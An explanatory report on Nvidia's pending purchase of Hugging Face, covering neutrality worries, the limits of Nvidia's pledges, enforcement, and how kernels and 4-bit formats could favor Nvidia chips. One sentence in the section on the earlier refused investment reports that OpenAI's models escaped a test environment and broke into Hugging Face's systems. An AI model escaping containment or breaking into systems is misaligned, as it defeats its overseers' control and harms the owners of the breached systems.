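# Neutrality concerns about Hugging Face under Nvidia ownership

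## Hugging Face, Nvidia and the agreed sale

Hugging Face runs the main public website for sharing artificial intelligence models. In September 2026 Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips that run such models, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed, but it has already started an argument about neutrality, because people who use chips from Nvidia's competitors also rely on the site.

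Three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, Fortune). Its website and storage service, the Hub, does for AI roughly what GitHub does for ordinary program code. Developers publish models there, along with the datasets used to train and test them and small applications that show what a model can do. Other people search, compare and download what has been published.

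In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the announcement of the purchase, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that more than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies use the Hub, and that it hosts half a million datasets, a million applications and more than 3 million models. These figures come from the buyer, and Huang did not say how active a person must be to count as a user. They are plausible next to Hugging Face's figures for 2025, which were 13 million users and more than two million public models, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026).

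Public models are free to download. Hugging Face earns its money mainly from cloud services, such as private versions of the Hub and managed machines where customers can run models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). The company also maintains Transformers, an open-source library that holds the reference code for most of the model designs on the Hub. A good part of the neutrality argument concerns this library.

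### Open-weight models and the chips they need

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best-known products under their own control, and customers send in requests over the internet without having to choose a chip. People who download a model from the Hub must either choose a chip or rent a machine from someone who already has. That chip is usually made by Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*).

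Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference. The input passes through a long chain of calculations, most of them multiplications of large tables of numbers, and a language model repeats the chain for every fragment of a word it produces. A model with 70 billion weights that uses all of them each time needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per fragment, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. At the common size of 16 bits per weight, it also fills 140 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary processor can run such a model only very slowly, so people use accelerators, chips built to carry out many AI calculations at once. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators called GPUs (graphics processing units), Google has its TPUs, and Amazon has its Trainium chips.

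A chip needs software to run a model's weights. Library code such as Transformers specifies which calculations to perform and in what order. Kernels, small programs that each carry out one calculation on one type of chip, then perform them. Programmers usually tune a kernel to its chip's memory and circuitry, and a kernel that is fast on an Nvidia GPU may be slow on an AMD one or not run at all. Most kernels for Nvidia's chips depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software layer for programming its GPUs, which does not run natively on other companies' GPUs.

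Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory and time, raises the same difficulty. At 4 bits each, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35. But a chip benefits only if someone has written kernels for it that can read the compressed format. The same downloaded file can therefore run fast on one accelerator, slowly on another and not at all on a third.

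On a press call about the purchase, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, Justin Boitano, said that weights are just numbers and that open inference programs already run them on every available accelerator. Industry analyst Zeus Kerravala reports the exchange in *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Boitano is right about the weights, but how well a model runs on a particular chip depends on software that needs continued development.

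### The buyer, its rivals and the earlier investors

Nvidia mainly sells GPUs, and around them it has built CUDA, networking equipment, inference software and AI frameworks, a range that Forrester analyst Charlie Dai lists in ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*. For the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or 93 percent, came from its data center business. Hugging Face takes in about $150 million a year, so its current income can hardly matter to Nvidia.

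AMD, Intel and Qualcomm sell chips that compete with Nvidia's. Some of Nvidia's large customers are also competitors, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) names Tesla, OpenAI, Google and Amazon among those whose chips threaten to take business from it. All of these companies have reason to care whether open-weight models run well on non-Nvidia hardware.

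Several of Nvidia's rivals own part of Hugging Face. In 2023 the company raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Salesforce's investment arm led the round, and TechSpot lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and IBM as the other investors. Hugging Face signed a partnership with Nvidia the same year, linking its models to Nvidia's cloud service, and it also works with AMD, Google and Amazon. The sale would end this balance between chip makers, and Nvidia's rivals would receive part of the price.

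### From a refused investment to a sale

In late 2025, according to press reports, Nvidia offered to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a valuation of $7 billion. Hugging Face declined, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. Forlini, citing the Financial Times, adds that the investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and that the founders wanted to keep the platform independent. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, has not confirmed any of this. When reporters asked him about the offer in September 2026, he said that press accounts of the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

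If the reports are right, the founders refused half a billion dollars from Nvidia because the stake it would have bought, about 7 percent at that valuation, was too much for Nvidia to hold. Within a year they agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company. Delangue's explanation is that Hugging Face had turned down many offers over the years and that "this summer the planets aligned". Forlini thinks he was referring partly to an open letter that Delangue and Huang had both signed, urging the US government to support open-weight models. In July, OpenAI also disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

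News of a sale came out in the last full week of August. Business Insider reported serious talks but no signed agreement. On 26 August The Information (2026) reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.9 billion, relying on one unnamed person with knowledge of the agreement. Other companies had looked at Hugging Face too, Salesforce reportedly among them. Nvidia confirmed the purchase on 3 September and gave the price as exactly $12,930,300,000. (The digits 129303 are the hugging-face emoji's number in Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.)

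About $11.9 billion of the price goes to Hugging Face's investors. Up to $1 billion more, in Nvidia equity, is meant to retain employees who join Nvidia, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, citing Reuters. Hugging Face is to keep its brand and leadership. Huang also promised that the platform would remain open and would not require Nvidia hardware.

The total is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*, concludes that Nvidia is paying more for a position at the center of open-source AI than for the existing business. That seems the only sensible reading, and it helps explain the suspicion. Nvidia must expect most of its return to come from something other than Hugging Face's current sales, and much of the neutrality debate consists of guesses about the source of that return.

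Nvidia told the US securities regulator that it expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. The sale was still pending in mid-November 2026, so any claim about how Nvidia behaves as the Hub's owner is a forecast. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep public promises, marks every commitment about the Hub as not yet due. On 13 November, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) also described the purchase as still to come, and reported that Delangue had reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI. He did so because Huang had resigned two days earlier. Nvidia has since ruled out Huang's return, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026).

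### Three levels of neutrality

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "neutral" to mean different things. Huang can truthfully say that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips, and a critic can truthfully answer that the platform could still favor them. This report therefore distinguishes three levels of neutrality: open access, hardware support and equal treatment. These levels were devised for this report and are not a legal or industry standard, and neither company has adopted them.

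Open access means that anyone may upload and download the models and datasets they choose. For example, Eric Hartford, an independent developer, uses the Hub to publish Dolphin, an open-weight model that competes for users with Nvidia's own models. The Hub meets this level as long as he can keep publishing Dolphin there and anyone can download it.

Hardware support means that the platform and its software work with accelerators from Nvidia's rivals. If the stranger who downloads Dolphin owns an AMD GPU, the model should load through Transformers on that GPU and give correct answers at a reasonable speed. Ynetnews' *Nvidia’s next AI play* notes that developers already use Hugging Face for models that run on hardware from AMD, Google and others. Those developers would be worse off if this support weakened.

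Equal treatment also requires that the owner get no advantage in ranking, defaults, timing, promotion or information. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the Hub and describes itself as the largest contributor there. If a search for speech-recognition models listed Nvidia's first because Nvidia owned the site, the Hub would no longer treat contributors equally, even though every competing model would still be available and run on the same chips as before.

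Breaches also get harder to detect at each level. A ban on somebody's uploads would be public within hours. A missing kernel for an AMD chip shows up as an error message or a poor speed test, though outsiders may argue over whether the cause is neglect or a shortage of engineers. A small change to a ranking formula, or a few weeks' advance notice of a new model design, could go unnoticed outside the company for a long time.

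### The worries and who raised them

There are three main concerns about Nvidia's ownership. Nvidia could let the software for open-weight models, especially Transformers, work sooner or better on its own chips than on other companies'. It could use the Hub to steer users toward its own hardware and models through defaults, ranking, price or convenience, without blocking the alternatives. And it could learn from developers' activity on the Hub which models and designs are becoming more popular before its competitors do.

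Hartford, the most prominent named source for the worry about software, told Forlini that ownership by Nvidia would change the incentives of the people who maintain Transformers. Forlini also writes that "some say" Hugging Face already leans subtly toward Nvidia, but Hartford is the only critic she names. Kerravala reports, without giving names, that "some analysts and developers" similarly fear Nvidia will gradually neglect rival hardware until its own chips are the only practical choice. NitrAI, a community member, wrote on Hugging Face's own site, in *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face*, that the site's appeal had been as a neutral location for testing models on one's "silicon of choice". Nobody seems to have surveyed developers, so it is unclear how many share these views.

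Journalists and analysts have raised the question of steering more than developers have. Axios itself lists it as the thing to watch after the purchase. Forlini observes that Nvidia, as owner, could advertise its own models on the Hub. Kerravala favors the deal overall but wants to see whether rival chip makers keep an equal footing in the documentation and whether model pages still give proper space to other hardware. More generally, Nadkarni, a commentator quoted in The Deep View's *Nvidia eyes Hugging Face in full-stack AI push*, expects fewer "ecosystem-neutral" platforms if other chip makers make similar purchases.

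The point about data comes from two research firms that advise companies on technology. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would see which models are trending and which datasets customers download, weeks before the technology press did. Gartner's *NVIDIA’s Hugging Face Acquisition Bets on Open Weights* (2026) tells product managers to plan for their "pull data", the record of what they download, to become Nvidia's asset. Both firms are describing what a buyer of the Hub would get, and neither accuses Nvidia of planning anything improper, which makes their point harder to dismiss as hostility to Nvidia.

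None of these people works at Hugging Face. The two staff members in Forlini's report are Delangue, who defends the sale, and his co-founder Thomas Wolf, who looks back on how far the company has come. The critics infer their worries from Nvidia's position and incentives, and none claims to have seen a plan to favor Nvidia. The lack of complaints from staff is only weak evidence that the worries are unfounded, because employees who join Nvidia stand to share up to $1 billion of its equity.

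## What Nvidia promised and who could enforce it

Nvidia responded to these concerns on 3 September, the morning it confirmed the purchase. Huang's post appeared on the company's blog at 7:59 a.m. New York time. Four minutes later, Nvidia filed a Form 8-K, the notice US-listed companies use to tell investors about important events. Both documents contain promises about how Nvidia will run Hugging Face. The promises overlap but are not identical, and none covers equal treatment.

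### The wording of the promises

Huang began with the broadest promise, that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". This commits Nvidia to little, because "open" could mean that anyone may use the site or that the site favors nobody. He then promised more specifically that developers will choose the models, frameworks (general-purpose code libraries for building and running models), clouds, inference service providers and computing platforms they want. This covers hardware as well as access. But Huang promised only choice, which developers would still have if a page offered five chips with one selected by default.

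Huang then wrote that Nvidia compute "will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". Taha (2026) put this promise at the top of the news report *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. It is the clearest promise in the post and the easiest to test. It is also the easiest to keep, because it only rules out forcing anyone to use Nvidia compute, while the critics mostly fear neglect and favoritism. If Hartford's Dolphin model ran on an AMD GPU at a third of the speed that better kernels would allow, the GPU's owner might well buy from Nvidia next time without being required to.

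Huang also promised that Hugging Face will "continue to support" open models "from every model builder", along with "multi-cloud and multi-accelerator development and deployment". The second part is the closest he came to promising hardware support. "Continue" suggests that today's level of support is the baseline, but he did not describe that level or name any rival chip. Supporting just two kinds of accelerator would literally count as "multi-accelerator". A fair reader would take him to mean more, but Nvidia's lawyers could argue for the literal meaning.

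According to Inside the Suits, the 8-K contains three commitments: the platform will stay open, people can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and "other silicon vendors" will stay supported. The quoted phrase comes from the filing, where Nvidia named no rival either. *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), secwatch.observer's AI-generated summary of the filing, also mentions openness and support for other chip vendors. The commitment on uploads and downloads is more concrete than anything Huang wrote about access, but the filing omits the promise that Nvidia compute will not be required.

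That missing promise is a company statement as well as a personal one, although it is less formal than the 8-K. Inside the Suits treats it as Huang's own because he made it on his personal X account, but the same sentence is in the post he wrote as chief executive on Nvidia's corporate blog to announce a company transaction.

Nvidia also warned investors in the filing that new government restrictions could materially affect Hugging Face's operations, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Some groups are lobbying for stricter rules on open-source AI, and many important open models come from China. If the US government banned the distribution of Chinese models, the Hub would presumably have to remove them, despite what Huang had written about "every model builder". An independent Hugging Face would have the same problem,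 so this is not an effect of Nvidia's ownership.

The table sets each promise against the three levels of neutrality.

| Promise | Where Nvidia made it | Open access | Hardware support | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform stays open | Post and filing | Yes, in general terms | Unclear | No |
| Developers choose their models, frameworks, clouds, inference providers and computing platforms | Post | Yes | Yes, as a choice; nothing on performance | No |
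| Nvidia compute is not required | Post | No | Partly; rules out compulsion only | No |
| Support continues for open models from every builder | Post | Yes | No | No |
| People upload and download the models and datasets they choose | Filing | Yes, in the most concrete terms | No | No |
| Multi-cloud and multi-accelerator support continues | Post | No | Yes, with no standard of speed or timing | No |
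| Other silicon vendors stay supported | Filing | No | Yes, with no vendor named | No |

### What is missing

The last column matters most, because much of what the critics fear is unequal treatment. Nvidia could keep all of these promises and still rank its own models first in the Hub's search results or make its own hardware the default when a customer rents a machine. Hugging Face also passes some paid inference requests to outside companies that run the models. Huang promised that developers will choose among these companies, but he made no promise about how the Hub will route a request when a developer has not chosen.

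The pledge also would not stop Nvidia from promoting its own models on the Hub, the possibility that Forlini raised. Huang wrote nothing about who inside Nvidia may see records of what people search for and download.

The pledge's most serious omission on hardware support may be timing. If a popular new model design came out in 2028, Transformers could have code tuned for Nvidia's GPUs on the first day and the equivalent for AMD's GPUs five months later. Every sentence of the pledge would still be true, because developers could choose AMD, Nvidia compute would not be required, and Hugging Face would support several accelerators. But AMD would have missed the months in which most people decide what to run the new model on.

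Nvidia also didn't say how many years the pledge would last or give a procedure for changing its policy, though "will remain" and "continue" sound permanent. Inside the Suits therefore set its own schedule for checking the promises, once when the sale closes and again a year later.

These omissions may not all be deliberate. Huang's post is a short announcement, and few companies would put ranking rules in one. Nvidia may not have settled such questions in September, and it has no right to run the Hub until the sale closes. But neither company appears to have published more detailed commitments since then.

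### Delangue's assurance

The word "neutral" comes from interviews and press calls and does not appear in Huang's post. On the day of the announcement, Delangue said in a television interview that Hugging Face's three founders and whole team would join Nvidia, and that the goal was to keep running an "independently neutral platform" within it, according to CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026). When a reporter asked about hardware neutrality, Boitano, the Nvidia vice president, said Nvidia was "incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral" because the Hub can add developers only if they trust it and can run their models anywhere, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*.

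Delangue's assurance of independence is stronger than anything in Huang's post, but Delangue did not explain how it would work. Nvidia could take specific steps to protect the Hub's independence, such as giving it a separate board with outside members, publishing the Hub's ranking rules and letting an auditor check them, or barring Nvidia's chip and sales teams from the Hub's data. Neither company appears to have announced any of these. Kerravala asks in SiliconANGLE whether the Hugging Face team will keep the right to decide the Hub's policies independently. Without that right, Delangue's assurance describes only what he intends to do, and Nvidia could remove him from his job.

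He would have some informal power. Huang told CNBC that Hugging Face's talent is "absolutely everything", and Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion in equity to retain the company's staff. If the founders resigned in protest over a Hub that favored Nvidia, it would hurt Nvidia considerably. But the equity also gives the founders a reason to stay. Companies usually pay out retention equity over several years, so an employee who leaves early loses part of it. Nvidia has not published the terms for Hugging Face.

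### Who could enforce the promises

Nvidia's promises concern what it does after the sale closes, so until then there is hardly anything to enforce. Hugging Face still runs the Hub, and US competition law forbids a buyer from taking control of a company before the purchase is complete.

Nvidia's promises would be strongest as terms of the merger agreement, its contract with Hugging Face. The Energy Mag writes that the platform will stay open "under the terms of the deal", which would mean that the promises are in the contract. This is probably loose wording, since Inside the Suits and secwatch.observer both describe commitments that Nvidia made in the filing and do not mention a contract term. The agreement does not appear to be public. Nvidia filed its 8-K under the heading "Other Events" rather than the one for material agreements, which would have required it to summarize the main terms.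 It seems to have judged that a purchase worth about 11 percent of one quarter's revenue was not material.

Even a contract term might not help much, because Nvidia will own Hugging Face once the sale closes, and a subsidiary does not sue its parent. The former shareholders could sue only if the agreement gave them that right. Most of them will have taken their cash and have no further interest in how the Hub treats AMD's chips. The exceptions are AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Google and Amazon, which all invested in Hugging Face in 2023. They had a reason to ask for binding promises on hardware, but it is not publicly known whether they did or whether they held enough shares to insist. AMD, Google and Amazon also have partnerships with Hugging Face. Such contracts normally survive a change of owner, so they may protect rival hardware better than the pledge does, at least until they expire.

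Nvidia's shareholders could sue for securities fraud, relying on both the blog post and the filing. They would have to prove that Nvidia misled them about something important to investors. A promise is fraudulent only if the company did not intend to keep it when it made it. Nvidia would not have committed fraud if it sincerely intended in 2026 to support AMD's chips and changed its mind in 2029. The shareholders would also need to have lost money, and a Hub that pushed people toward Nvidia's chips might well make them richer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case without proving a loss, but it too would have to show that the statement was misleading when Nvidia made it. Putting the promises in a federal filing makes it riskier for Nvidia to lie about its plans but does not oblige it to carry them out.

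Consumer-protection law fits the problem better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, and it does not have to prove intent. It has applied this power to promises a buyer inherits. In 2014, when Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau warned both companies that they would have to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises to its users. The FTC could make a similar argument if Nvidia began to require its own GPUs for some service on the Hub, because Huang's sentence on that point is clear. Its case over a slow AMD kernel would be much weaker, because Nvidia never promised any particular speed. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC's statute. State consumer laws often let them sue, but usually only if they have lost money, which someone who downloads free models would struggle to show.

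Users' contract with Hugging Face is its terms of service, and websites generally keep the right to change those. But a company that pays for a private version of the Hub could ask for a clause on AMD or Google hardware when it next renews. If Hugging Face agreed, the company could sue over a breach without having to interpret a blog post.

Delangue says unhappy users can leave. "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it," he said, meaning that anyone may copy the code and develop it separately. Kerravala calls the risk of users leaving the real governance mechanism. He thinks it is stronger than any promise, because Nvidia is paying for trust that would disappear if the platform favored its owner. He has a good case for Transformers, because its license lets anyone copy and change the code, and Nvidia could not withdraw that permission for versions already released.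 AMD could pay engineers to maintain a copy that ran well on its chips.

The argument is weaker for the Hub. Someone who copies the code does not get the models stored on Hugging Face's servers or the people who look for them there. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that the Hub is the single center for sharing open-weight models and that its address is written into the library's code as the default. A programmer could easily change the address but would need another Hub to point it to. Users could therefore punish Nvidia more easily for neglecting rival chips in the library than for showing favoritism on the website.

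Competition regulators could go further than any of these parties by making the promises a binding condition of approval. Le Monde Informatique reports that the purchase is already under review, with the US Justice Department involved.

### The pledge after Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on 11 November. Nvidia gave no reason in the filing that reported his resignation. The next day it announced that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, would serve as interim chief executive, and that Harvey Jones would become the board's first chair. Kress will keep her finance post while the board looks for a permanent chief executive inside and outside Nvidia.

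Inside the Suits observes that neither the filing nor the press release mentions Hugging Face. Jones said he expected Nvidia's "customer commitments" to continue without interruption, and Kress listed developers among the people Nvidia serves. Neither remark can easily be read as a renewal of the pledge. Nvidia does not appear to have withdrawn or restated the pledge since.

The resignation does not formally change Nvidia's commitments. The three in the 8-K are the company's own, and so, for the reason given above, is the promise that its compute will not be required. Kress already ran Nvidia's finances when it agreed to the purchase, which is some reason to expect continuity.

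Nvidia has lost Jensen Huang, who argued for the policy. When CNBC's interviewer asked why Nvidia would not simply make Hugging Face run on its hardware alone, Huang replied, "That's just not the open ethos." He added that Nvidia's business benefits whenever AI advances, and said his first reaction to Delangue's approach had been to wish that Hugging Face would carry on alone. A successor could accept the business argument without caring about openness. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that his departure could weaken the open-model ecosystem he had spent years championing. That report is about Nvidia's support for open models in general, but his absence also matters for neutrality because Nvidia promised nothing on issues such as ranking or the timing of support for AMD's chips. On those issues,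 users were relying on the judgment of whoever ran the company, and they do not yet know who that will be.

Delangue called Huang's exit a truly sad day and wrote on X that Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI harder than ever. He may well mean it, but Hugging Face could do that and still favor one company's chips.

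## How model software could come to favor Nvidia's chips

The software concern is that open-weight models will gradually come to work better on Nvidia's chips than on others. People often call such models "optimized for Nvidia", which can mean three things. A developer can design a model around a chip, a publisher can release the weights in a number format that only some chips handle natively, and a programmer can write faster kernels for one chip. Different people make these decisions, and Hugging Face influences some of the decisions much more than others.

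Developers design a model around a chip before they train it. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that favored AMD. Meta's engineers had spent years tuning its large recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, for Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's comparable B200 has 180. The engineers changed the models and the training settings to use the extra memory, and training ran 20 percent faster. Someone who downloads a finished model can't change its structure like this without retraining it. Hugging Face has little influence at this stage, because other organizations design most of the models on the Hub. Forlini suggests it could still affect design indirectly, because creators might build for Nvidia hardware if that became the easiest way to launch a model on Hugging Face.

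A number format is easier to change afterwards, though changing it loses some accuracy. Kernels don't change the model at all. A new kernel for Nvidia's GPUs can widen the speed gap between them and AMD's GPUs without making AMD's any slower. Hugging Face helps to write and distribute kernels.

### From published weights to a running chip

Suppose someone with an AMD GPU downloads a new language model with 70 billion weights on the day of its release. The weights come with a short configuration file that lists the name of the model's design and its dimensions. Transformers uses the name to find the matching design code, which is written in PyTorch, a general-purpose library for AI programming. If that code doesn't exist yet, the user can do little with the weights unless the model's maker included its own code.

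The model's maker usually writes the design code or helps Hugging Face's staff write it, and Hugging Face's maintainers decide when to accept it. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), the Transformers library covered more than 400 designs by December 2025 and had been gaining one to three a week for five years. Most of this code is neutral between GPU makers because it uses PyTorch, which runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple.

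It is less neutral toward Google. In the same release, Hugging Face dropped support for TensorFlow and Flax, two alternatives to PyTorch. Flax is built on JAX, a Google library that works especially well on TPUs. Hugging Face said it was working with partners to keep its models compatible with JAX, but TPU users still lost a direct way to run them. Nvidia had no control over Hugging Face at the time, and Hugging Face most likely dropped the other versions because too few people used them to justify maintaining them. If it made the same decision for the same reason in 2028, many people would blame Nvidia.

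The next choice is which kernels to use. PyTorch has a general version of every common operation, and programmers write faster versions for particular chips. Hugging Face's *Kernels*, part of the Transformers documentation, describes an option users can turn on that detects their chip, downloads a ready-built kernel for it from the Hub, and uses ordinary PyTorch if there is none. The documentation lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel, but not Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. If a kernel is missing for the AMD owner's chip, the model will therefore usually still run, but slowly, and the owner may never find out why.

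Chip makers, Hugging Face's staff and volunteers all write these kernels. Hugging Face chooses which ones Transformers uses by default, and users can substitute their own or switch them off. So far the company has put real work into supporting hardware other than Nvidia's. Its list of kernel articles, *Blog posts*, includes one on writing kernels for AMD's MI300 and another on building them for ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. *Introducing @huggingface/kernels* announces the release of 207 kernels for WebGPU, a standard that lets web browsers use a GPU from any major maker.

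Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on a kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates parts of its input to one another. On the same chip, an MI350X, software tuning alone cut the kernel's running time from 1.47 milliseconds to 0.59.

A compiler then turns the kernels into instructions for a particular chip. Chip makers write much of this software, so Hugging Face has the least control here. AMD's tools translate CUDA code for its own GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues found that most programs ran after translation with little manual work. Making the programs run well was harder. Nvidia GPUs handle threads, the parallel strands of a calculation, in groups of 32, while AMD's handle them in groups of 64, so a kernel with a fixed group size of 32 will probably waste part of an AMD chip. Kernels that relied heavily on thousands of threads updating the same place in memory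 could also run more than ten times slower on the MI350X than on the B200, until Meta's engineers rewrote them to add up results in small groups first.

### Number formats and a worked example

The model's publisher chooses the number format of the released weights, although others can convert them later. Two 4-bit formats shrink the 70-billion-weight model from 140 gigabytes to less than 40, and one of those formats belongs to Nvidia.

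Both formats use a 4-bit number that can take only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Real weights vary much more than that, so the formats divide them into small blocks and store a scale for each block. To recover a weight, the chip or its software multiplies the 4-bit value by the block's scale. For example, a stored 3 in a block with a scale of 0.25 stands for 0.75.

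MXFP4 is the open standard. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), written on behalf of AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm, defines it. Each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. The scale adds 0.25 bits (8/32) to each weight, for a total of 4.25 bits.

Nvidia's own format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 weights, so the 8-bit scale adds 0.5 bits per weight, for a total of 4.5. The scale can also take fractional values such as 1.5, which lets it fit the weights in a block more closely. Another 32-bit scale covers each whole table of weights and adds almost nothing to the size. Modal's *block quants* calls the format proprietary and dates it to June 2025, less than two years after Nvidia helped write the open standard.

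Nvidia had a technical reason to depart from the standard. Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that converting the model DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 8 bits to NVFP4 reduced accuracy by 1 percent or less on key language tasks, and it rates MXFP4 as more likely to lose accuracy noticeably. These are Nvidia's claims about its own product, but NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scales should reduce rounding errors.

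The sizes below assume the publisher converts every weight. Real files are usually somewhat larger because publishers often keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size of the 70-billion-weight model | Chips with native support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 140 GB | Nearly all current accelerators |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 37.2 GB | Nvidia Blackwell; AMD MI350X and MI355X |
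| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 39.4 GB | Nvidia Blackwell and later |

In its comparison of the MXFP4 and NVFP4 formats, NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* says that NVFP4 "needs Blackwell", the Nvidia chip generation that includes the B200. jvoltci's *MXFP4 / NVFP4* lists MXFP4 support on AMD's MI355X, a liquid-cooled version of the MI350X with the same architecture. Public information on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips is less complete, and a buyer would have to check each generation separately.

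Chips without native NVFP4 support can still use an NVFP4 file. A chip with native support feeds the 4-bit values and their scales straight into its multiplication circuits in a single instruction, as sysdesign-wiki's *MXFP microscaling formats* explains for the open formats. On any other chip, a kernel can first unpack the values to 8 or 16 bits and then multiply them at the slower rate for that size. The memory savings remain, so the model still fits on one 48-gigabyte card when the 16-bit version would need several.

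How much speed an AMD owner loses depends on how the chip is used. A chip that answers one user at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory. The MI350X can read up to 8 terabytes a second, so reading 140 gigabytes takes at least 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to about 57 word fragments a second. Reading 39.4 gigabytes takes 4.9 milliseconds and raises the limit to about 203. An AMD owner with an efficient unpacking kernel could get much of that improvement from an NVFP4 file.

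With long prompts, by contrast, arithmetic limits the speed. This model needs 140 billion operations per fragment, so a prompt of 10,000 fragments takes about 1.4 quadrillion. The MI350X's peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 2.3 quadrillion operations a second, at which the prompt would take 0.61 seconds. NVIDIA gives a peak of 15 quadrillion for NVFP4 on its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which would cut the time to 0.09 seconds. No chip reaches its peak in practice, and SemiAnalysis' *NVFP4* points out that even on Blackwell the gain appears only if the inference software supports the model properly. But a company that processes long documents all day would notice a gap anywhere near that size.

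With an MXFP4 version, the AMD owner could use the chip's 4-bit circuits and close much of the gap. Anyone can make this version if the publisher has also released the 16-bit weights. If the publisher has released only NVFP4, the conversion rounds the weights a second time. For example, a stored 3 with a scale of 1.5 stands for 4.5, but MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, so the nearest value it can represent is 4. This second rounding may become more common, since Modal reports that some of the top open models, such as DeepSeek-V4, already train in 4-bit formats and so may have no higher-precision original to convert.

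Models published in MXFP4 can run on both companies' chips, because Blackwell supports MXFP4 as well as NVFP4. Nvidia can still make NVFP4 more convenient. It offers software that converts models to NVFP4 and saves them in Hugging Face's file layout, and the Hub already held NVFP4 versions of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Llama 3 when Nvidia introduced the format. As the Hub's owner, Nvidia could offer automatic conversion to NVFP4 and leave MXFP4 conversion to volunteers. That would be legal and useful to most users, but it would put AMD at a disadvantage.

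### Hartford's gatekeeper argument

Hartford's case against the purchase rests on the Transformers library, which he told Forlini is "the gatekeeper for model releases". He says Hugging Face has always had a natural bias toward Nvidia because most users have Nvidia chips, but it had no reason of its own to want AMD to do badly. Under Nvidia, he says, the same staff will be "unnaturally incentivized to favor Nvidia and disfavor Nvidia's competitors". He attributes this to the dynamics of ownership and says he is not alleging a conspiracy.

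Hugging Face's own statements support the first half of the argument. The company calls Transformers the "source of truth" for model designs. *The Transformers Library*, its 2025 statement of strategy, says that if Transformers supports a design, people should be able to expect support everywhere else. This matters because companies with many users usually run models in faster inference programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, rather than in Transformers itself. The programmers who write these programs usually start from the Transformers code, according to *transformers write once run everywhere*, a 2026 conference slide deck.

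Dependence on Transformers is growing. Programmers used to rewrite each model design for vLLM by hand, but vLLM can now run many models directly from their Transformers code. Mellor and Lysandre report that for many designs this is at least as fast as the handwritten versions. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but more people have to wait for Hugging Face's maintainers.

But a model's maker can get around the gate by publishing its own code with the weights or writing directly for vLLM, and a large laboratory with a popular model will have no trouble getting attention. The design code also contains little that is specific to any one chip. Hugging Face leaves the most specialized speed optimization to the inference programs, so a maintainer who wanted to hurt AMD could do little by altering the design code, and anyone could read the alteration.

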